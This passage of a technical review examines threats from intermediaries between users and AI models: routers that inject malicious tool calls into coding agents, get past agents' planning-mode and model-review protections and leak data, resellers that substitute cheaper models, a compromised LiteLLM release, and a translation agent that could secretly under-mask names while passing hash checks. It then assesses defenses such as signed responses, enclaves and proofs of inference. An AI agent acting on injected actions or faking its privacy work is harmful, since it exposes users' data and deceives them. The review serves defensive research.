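Fu and colleagues tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious actions by hand, 100 of them designed to leak private data, and inserted each one into three programming tasks, giving 1,200 runs per setting. They replayed the model's recorded answers, so differences between runs came mainly from the tampering.

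None of the agents' built-in protections blocked any malicious actions. Some of these protections rely on the model's cooperation. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, instructs the model not to change anything, but a router can insert a malicious action after the model has answered. Other agents ask a model to review risky actions, but that request also goes through the router.

Users would have had few other clues to the tampering. In a comparison of four models, it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

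The researchers then tried two extra checks with Claude Code.

| Check | Malicious actions blocked | Harmless actions, as a share of everything blocked |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved websites and software packages | 31% to 44% | 30% to 44% |
| Review by a separate model, reached without the router | 39% to 64% | 9% to 53% |

The ranges cover four ways of inserting the action and, for the second check, four reviewing models. A list of approved websites can't catch a harmful edit to a file already on the device, which may explain why it missed so much. A similar list blocked every malicious sample in a test by Liu and colleagues, but those samples all involved downloads or installations, the two things the list checks. In a further test, an attacker who knew about the list got past it every time.

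The 0% result doesn't show what an attentive user would catch, because Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one by one. They also used only three tasks and ran each combination once, so the 1,200 runs are much less varied than readers might assume.

### Services that may not use the model they sell

A router can also replace the model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They audited three between September and December 2025, testing eight models on each.

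The audit used fingerprinting, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (45.8%) failed. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly rejected 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a match doesn't prove which model is running.

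The privacy consequences of the 11 failures differ. In four of them, the answers matched a model from a different developer. For example, two services that sold GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model that anyone can download and run. Queries to these services may never have reached OpenAI, in which case OpenAI's promises about deleting data would not apply to them. The other seven matched another model from the same developer. In at least three of these cases, it was a newer or larger model than the one on sale. That would be an unlikely way to cheat customers, so the mismatch may reflect a mistake by the service or an error in the fingerprinting method.

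Passing a fingerprinting test doesn't show who receives the data. The test identifies the model, not the company running it, and anyone can run an open model such as DeepSeek's. A service can also send the query to the right provider and keep a copy.

Who runs the service therefore matters at least as much as which model it uses. Individuals whose identities were not transparent ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing, so a user who wanted old queries deleted might have no one to contact.

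Passing the test doesn't guarantee good answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, to save money, the resellers limited how much the model could reason. For someone asking about tramadol and citalopram, a wrong answer could be worse than the loss of privacy.

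### An honest operator with corrupted software

LiteLLM is an open-source router that many organisations run themselves, so the operator is often the user's employer. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two corrupted versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. According to GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), these versions collected credentials and files and sent them to a remote server. Anyone who had installed and run either version was advised to replace every credential it could have reached.

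LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used to check its code. GitLab also blames an access token exposed through Trivy. Help Net Security instead describes dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package by mistake. LiteLLM's explanation seems more reliable because GitLab's advisory supports it.

The sources also disagree about how long the compromised packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives an upload time of 10:39 and a block at 13:38, almost three hours later. An organisation that checked only the shorter period could have missed an infected installation.

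Help Net Security reports that the malicious code had access to every request and response on affected systems. GitLab's advisory mentions only credentials and files, so it's unclear whether the attackers copied anyone's queries. Operators who used LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package with fixed component versions, were not affected. That choice also protected their users, who probably didn't know about it.

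An honest operator's privacy policy offers no protection in a case like this, because the operator doesn't know what the software is doing. LiteLLM has also had ordinary security flaws. Crosley describes one, fixed in August 2026, that let any logged-in user make the router send out its operator's provider keys.

### How a translation agent can cheat

Gaikwad calls the translation agent in AVEC "semi-trusted" and accepts that it may apply weaker masking than it claims. It could also keep the original query or send it to someone else.

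Weak masking is the easiest of these to notice, if the device sees the masked text before it goes to the provider. If the text still contains the true name, "Dr Okafor", the masking may be weak. But with a list of 64 names and ε = 1, even an honest agent keeps the true name 4.1% of the time, so one appearance doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

Repeated queries give better evidence. If the agent secretly used ε = 5, it would keep the name about 70% of the time, or in 14 of 20 queries. An honest agent would keep it in five or more of 20 queries only about 0.1% of the time. A smaller deviation is much harder to catch. At ε = 2, the agent would keep the name 10.5% of the time, and the device would need roughly 170 independent replacements to distinguish this from the honest agent's 4.1% with a 5% risk of error either way.

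An agent that leaves a name unmasked can pass this off as a detector error, since detectors miss names even when nobody is cheating. Some cheating doesn't show in the text. For example, if the agent and the provider secretly agreed on how to choose the false names, the provider could work out the real ones even though the text looked perfectly masked to the user.

The device checks that the record AVEC's agent attaches is consistent with the settings the agent declared, but this doesn't prove that the agent used those settings. Every record passed the check in Gaikwad's simulation, but a cheating agent's record could have passed too.

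The evidence available to the user also depends on where the agent runs.

| What the agent does | Trace if it runs on another company's server | Trace if it runs on the user's device |
|---|---|---|
| Masks too little | Unmasked names, if the device gets to see the text | Unmasked names in the outgoing text |
| Chooses false names by a secret rule | None in the text | None in the text, though an expert might find the rule in the software |
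| Keeps the original | None | Possibly a stored copy |
| Sends the original elsewhere | None | An extra upload, unless the agent hides it in normal traffic |

If the server forwards the masked query directly to the provider, the user may not be able to see whether the names were removed. The user can learn little from the answer, because even an honest server would put the right names back before returning it. The device could ask for a copy of the masked text, but a dishonest server could show the user one version and send the provider another.

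## How a device can check an intermediary's work

A device can detect many of the changes an intermediary makes to a query or an answer, sometimes adding only a few milliseconds. But it can't find out afterwards whether the intermediary kept a copy. To keep a query confidential, the device has to encrypt it so that the intermediary can't read it, or verify the intermediary's program before sending anything. AVEC's built-in check, a hash of the translation agent's declared settings, doesn't encrypt the query, verify the agent's program or detect weak masking.

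### What AVEC's hash covers

For each query, AVEC's translation agent writes a record of the privacy budget, the other settings, the items it replaced, a policy identifier and the time, and adds a hash of these fields. The device recalculates the hash and accepts the record if the hashes match. A match shows only that the hash was calculated from the fields in that record. Gaikwad mentions no signature, so anyone who changed the record could also calculate a new hash.

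The record contains nothing derived from the original text, because such data could leak what the masking hides. The record therefore can't be used to check whether the agent applied the settings it declared, so an agent can declare ε = 1 and still leave every name in the query.

Gaikwad proves that no hash of this kind can certify differential privacy. The proof compares two agents with the same hash, one private and one not. Suppose both declare ε = 1 and a list of 64 names. The honest agent applies randomised response to every name. The dishonest agent does the same, except that it always leaves "Okafor" unchanged. Their records can be identical, so a device that sees only the hash can't tell them apart.

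The dishonest agent nevertheless provides no differential privacy between the two names. The masked query contains "Mensah" 4.1% of the time when the original name is Mensah and never when it is Okafor, and no finite ε allows a probability to drop from 4.1% to zero.

The theorem applies to a device that has only the hash and the published policy, with "no attested execution trace". It doesn't rule out checks that use the masked text, the agent's random numbers or its program.

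Gaikwad doesn't describe a simulated agent that masks badly and then writes a consistent record, so the simulation's perfect verification results don't show whether the checks would catch this kind of cheating.

### Where the agent runs

In AVEC, the device is supposed to check the record "before any data leaves the device", which makes sense only if the translation agent runs on the device too. The record then passes between two programs on a device that Gaikwad already assumes is trustworthy. The user would gain more from published source code that others can inspect and rebuild. A formal proof might still help an outsider, such as a regulator checking whether a hospital's phones mask patients' names.

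Gaikwad's concern about serving millions of users suggests that the agent runs on another company's server. If so, even a perfect proof of masking would show only that the provider received less information, and the translation company would still have the full query.

A remote agent is easier to check if it returns the masked text to the device, and the device itself sends that text to the provider. The agent then can't show the user one version and forward another. The next two checks assume this arrangement.

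### Counting the names that survive

If an agent declares ε = 1 with a list of 64 names but secretly uses ε = 3, it keeps the true name 24% of the time instead of 4.1%. Over 30 independent replacements, the device should see about one true name from an honest agent and about seven from the dishonest one.

Suppose the device rejects any agent that leaves four or more of 30 true names unchanged. It would wrongly reject an honest agent 3.4% of the time and miss the dishonest one 4.6% of the time. Smaller budgets are harder to check. If the agent declares ε = 0.05, which is closer to what AVEC's budget rule is meant to produce, but uses ε = 1, the survival rate rises only from 1.6% to 4.1%. The device would need more than 400 replacements to detect this with similar confidence.

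AVEC's users can't collect that much evidence from real queries, because their total privacy budget covers only one or two replacements at ε = 1. The device could instead send test queries with invented names, which use none of the budget because they reveal nothing about the user. The tests have to look real, because an agent that recognises them would pass. An agent that masks badly only for a few chosen customers would also pass.

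Counting surviving names also can't reveal whether the agent kept a copy of the original.

### Recomputing the masking from a seed

The device can do better than counting if it controls the agent's random numbers. It chooses a seed, a short secret number that a standard function expands into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The agent uses this sequence to make its replacements, and the device repeats the calculation and compares the results.

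Suppose the next number in the sequence is 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 1. At ε = 1, a number below 0.041 means the agent keeps the true name. The rest of the scale is divided into 63 equal steps, one for each of the other names, and 0.53 falls in the 33rd. The agent must move 33 places down the list from "Okafor", starting again at the top if necessary. If it returns any other name, the device detects a problem immediately. Unlike a count of surviving names, this check also catches an agent that picks false names by a secret rule.

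The device must keep the seed from the provider, which could otherwise count 33 places back and find the real name. Some protocols have both sides contribute to the randomness, so that neither can control the result. According to *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026), this is safe if the masked output is statistically independent of the share that the other side knows. In AVEC the device can choose the whole seed, since it has no reason to weaken its own user's privacy.

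But recomputing a replacement takes as much work as making it. If the device has the list and the seed, it could mask the name itself. A remote agent is useful mainly for finding the sensitive items, which may need a larger model than the device can run. The agent could return just the positions of those items and leave the replacements to the device.

The device would then only need to check whether the agent missed anything. It could search the outgoing text for names in the user's contacts and calendar, but it would have no similar list for an unusual illness or a revealing combination of job and town.

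### Signatures from the provider

Routers need a different kind of check, because the device doesn't know in advance what the provider's answer should be. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested checks on the user's side, then called for providers to guarantee the integrity of their output. Luo and colleagues designed a system, sign-c, for this purpose.

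In sign-c, a gateway on the provider's side signs part of each response, and a small program on the user's device checks the signature before the agent acts. The router has no signing key, so it can't produce a valid signature for an altered response. The gateway signs

(session, turn, H(request), H(tool calls))

where H is a hash. The session and turn numbers prevent the router from reusing an old response, and the hash of the request ties the response to the question. The tool calls include each tool's name, its arguments and the reason the model stopped. The device also signs its requests, so the gateway can detect changes on the way in.

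The gateway and the device convert the tool calls to a standard form before hashing them, because honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing when they forward a response. These changes don't affect what the agent does, but they break a signature on the exact bytes. Signing the whole message would be simpler, but when Luo and colleagues also signed the surrounding prose, the device rejected every honest response that had been reformatted.

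A router could instead delete the signature to make the device assume that the provider doesn't sign its responses. To prevent this, the device has to know beforehand that responses on this route are signed and which key to check them with. It can get this information directly from the provider over TLS, or with the checking program when the user installs it. The protection fails if the router's operator also supplies that program. Otherwise, the router can interfere only by refusing to forward the response, which the user will notice.

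In tests on simulated office, banking and travel tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, sign-c reduced the success rate of the router's attack from 75% to zero. Agents completed 81% of the users' tasks, compared with 87% without an attack. The device rejected none of 694 unaltered responses. However, the tests for false rejections covered only reordered fields and changed spacing, not routers that reassemble streamed answers or convert between providers' formats. Those changes could cause the device to reject responses from honest routers.

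The system added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call, which Luo and colleagues report as 0.0167% of the time the model took. The percentage is small partly because the median call took almost 18 seconds. For a one-second answer, the overhead would be about 0.3%, still negligible.

The main weakness for someone asking about tramadol is that sign-c doesn't sign ordinary prose. A router could change "don't take these together" to "these are safe together" without invalidating the signature. An optional layer encrypts the message body between the device and the gateway, leaving only fields such as the model's name readable. The encryption also detects changes, so it should protect the prose too, though Luo and colleagues still list unsigned prose as a limitation.

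Both layers need the provider's help. Luo and colleagues ran the gateway themselves for their tests. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues found that no provider enforced this kind of integrity between its model and the user's software.

### A router that can't read the traffic

Xie and colleagues built a router, AEGIS, that works without the provider's cooperation. The part that handles readable text runs inside an enclave, where it decrypts each request and passes both the request and the provider's answer along unchanged. The operator's ordinary software handles logins, billing and the choice of provider account, but never receives the readable text. That software can name a provider, but the enclave looks up the address in its own fixed list, so the operator can't redirect a query to another server.

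A program on the user's device verifies the enclave before sending the query. Some other attested gateways let the client check a signature only after the response arrives, by which time a dishonest operator could already have the query.

Someone still has to inspect the attested program, and Xie and colleagues kept the trusted relay to 851 lines of code to make this practical. They also applied a broader count to both AEGIS and the nearest open-source alternative, which came to 1,236 and 10,434 lines respectively. Users can build the program from source, check that the result has the expected measurement, and confirm that the operator published the same version in a public log.

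To test how easy the code is to review, the researchers planted ten faults and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. A malicious author would probably hide a fault more carefully, so this is weak evidence that a review would catch deliberate sabotage.

AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay running as an ordinary program added 3.7 milliseconds, and the enclave and its connections added the other 2.0. Opening a verified session took a further 12 milliseconds. Large uploads were delayed more, by 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request.

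The operator still sees which account sent the request, which provider received it, the number of tokens, and the size and timing of the messages. AEGIS adds no padding, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could use the sizes and timing to reconstruct text from a streamed answer. The operator is better placed to do this than most network observers because all the traffic passes through its machine and it can generate training examples from its own accounts.

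AEGIS also repackages the answer before sending it to the user, which removes any padding or batching that the provider added at the network level. Padding inside the message, such as OpenAI's "obfuscation" field, should remain because the enclave forwards the content unchanged.

Xie and colleagues assume that the enclave hardware is sound and exclude physical attacks. Their version runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so the user relies on Amazon instead of the router's operator. AEGIS forwards everything unchanged, so it can't translate between providers' formats, which is a common reason for using a router.

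*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes another attested gateway, which authorises each request separately and gives the user a signed record at the end. The record ties the authorised route to the complete response, so it could help settle a dispute later. AEGIS protects the live connection but doesn't provide such a record.

A remote translation agent could also run in an enclave. The device could then verify that the agent runs a program that masks names as promised and stores nothing. Gaikwad's theorem wouldn't apply, because the device would have evidence about the program itself. But software that finds and replaces names is likely to be much longer, and therefore harder to audit, than a relay that changes nothing.

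### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For example, it could show that an agent drew a false name with the right probabilities without revealing the true name.

*Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) presents such proofs for k-way randomised response, the method AVEC uses. In this system, a user's device proves to a server that it has correctly randomised a reading, such as electricity use or location. Making a proof took 0.6 to 1.8 seconds, depending on the version, and checking it took 5 to 7 milliseconds. Each value required sending only 200 to 485 bytes.

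In AVEC the roles would be reversed, with the translation agent proving its work to the user's device. The device already has the original query, so the agent doesn't need to hide it. Although the overhead of a zero-knowledge proof seems acceptable for a query with one or two names, recomputing the replacement from a seed would take much less work. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense for the outside regulator, who should be able to check the masking without seeing patients' names. The proof wouldn't show that the agent found every name or that it deleted the original.

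Proving that a particular language model produced an answer takes much more computation. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as a way to detect a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model or an attacker who alters the output. The device can't check the answer by running the model again, because that would require the model's weights, the full readable context and the random seed, which a customer of a closed model doesn't have (Song, *FlashProve-Next*, 2026).

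Proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, or about 18 days for a 2,000-token answer. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents.

The table compares Sable with Anthropic's FlashProve and with Song's system. The details of FlashProve come from Solberg and Song.

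| System | Largest model in the comparison | Proving cost | Proof size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model | 135 MiB | Reveals some of the computation, so it suits open models |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times the time needed to process the prompt | 18.8 MB | Checks one token by default, and not random sampling |
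| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B for the complete proof | 450 seconds of GPU time | 8 MiB | Checks random samples of the work |

Sable's proof takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, and a phone would have to download 135 MiB to verify a few kilobytes of text. Sable and FlashProve prove the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The proof would apply to users' answers only if the provider served them the whole-number version.

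Checking only samples of the work avoids much of the overhead but gives a weaker guarantee. With Song's default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass the check. A router that altered the finished answer should still fail, because the proof covers the exact response the provider sent.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking the values along a path through the neural network. Recording the whole computation in a form that can't be changed later took 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the proof took about 12. The proof must include some of the model's weights, which a company with a closed model may not want to reveal.

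If the user trusts the provider and doubts only the router, the provider's signature on the whole answer gives much the same protection as a proof of inference and takes only a few milliseconds to compute. Proofs of inference are worth the extra computation mainly when the user also doubts that the provider ran the promised model. They don't hide the query from the provider or a router.

### Which methods protect confidentiality

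In the table, confidentiality means that the intermediary can't read the query, and integrity means that the device can detect a wrong transformation or an altered answer.

| Method | Confidentiality | Integrity | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVEC's hash | No | No; it shows only that the record matches its hash | Translation agent |
| Counting surviving names | No | Detects large departures from the promised masking | Translation agent, by returning the masked text |
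| Recomputing from a seed | No | Detects any wrong replacement of an item the agent found | Translation agent |
| Zero-knowledge proof of masking | No | Detects wrong replacements without showing the original to the checker | Translation agent |
| sign-c, signatures only | No | Detects altered tool calls, but not altered prose | Provider |
| sign-c with encryption | Yes, except for routing fields, sizes and timing | Detects altered tool calls, and probably altered prose | Provider |
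| AEGIS | Yes, except for account details, sizes and timing | Prevents undetected changes by the router | Router's operator |
| Proof of inference | No | Detects altered answers and substituted models, within the limits of each system | Provider |

Only AEGIS and the encrypted version of sign-c offer both kinds of protection, and neither helps a user whose router or provider hasn't adopted it. Someone who uses a single provider can get similar protection against routers by connecting to it directly. They lose the router's shared account and easy switching between models, and the provider can again see the user's own account and network address.
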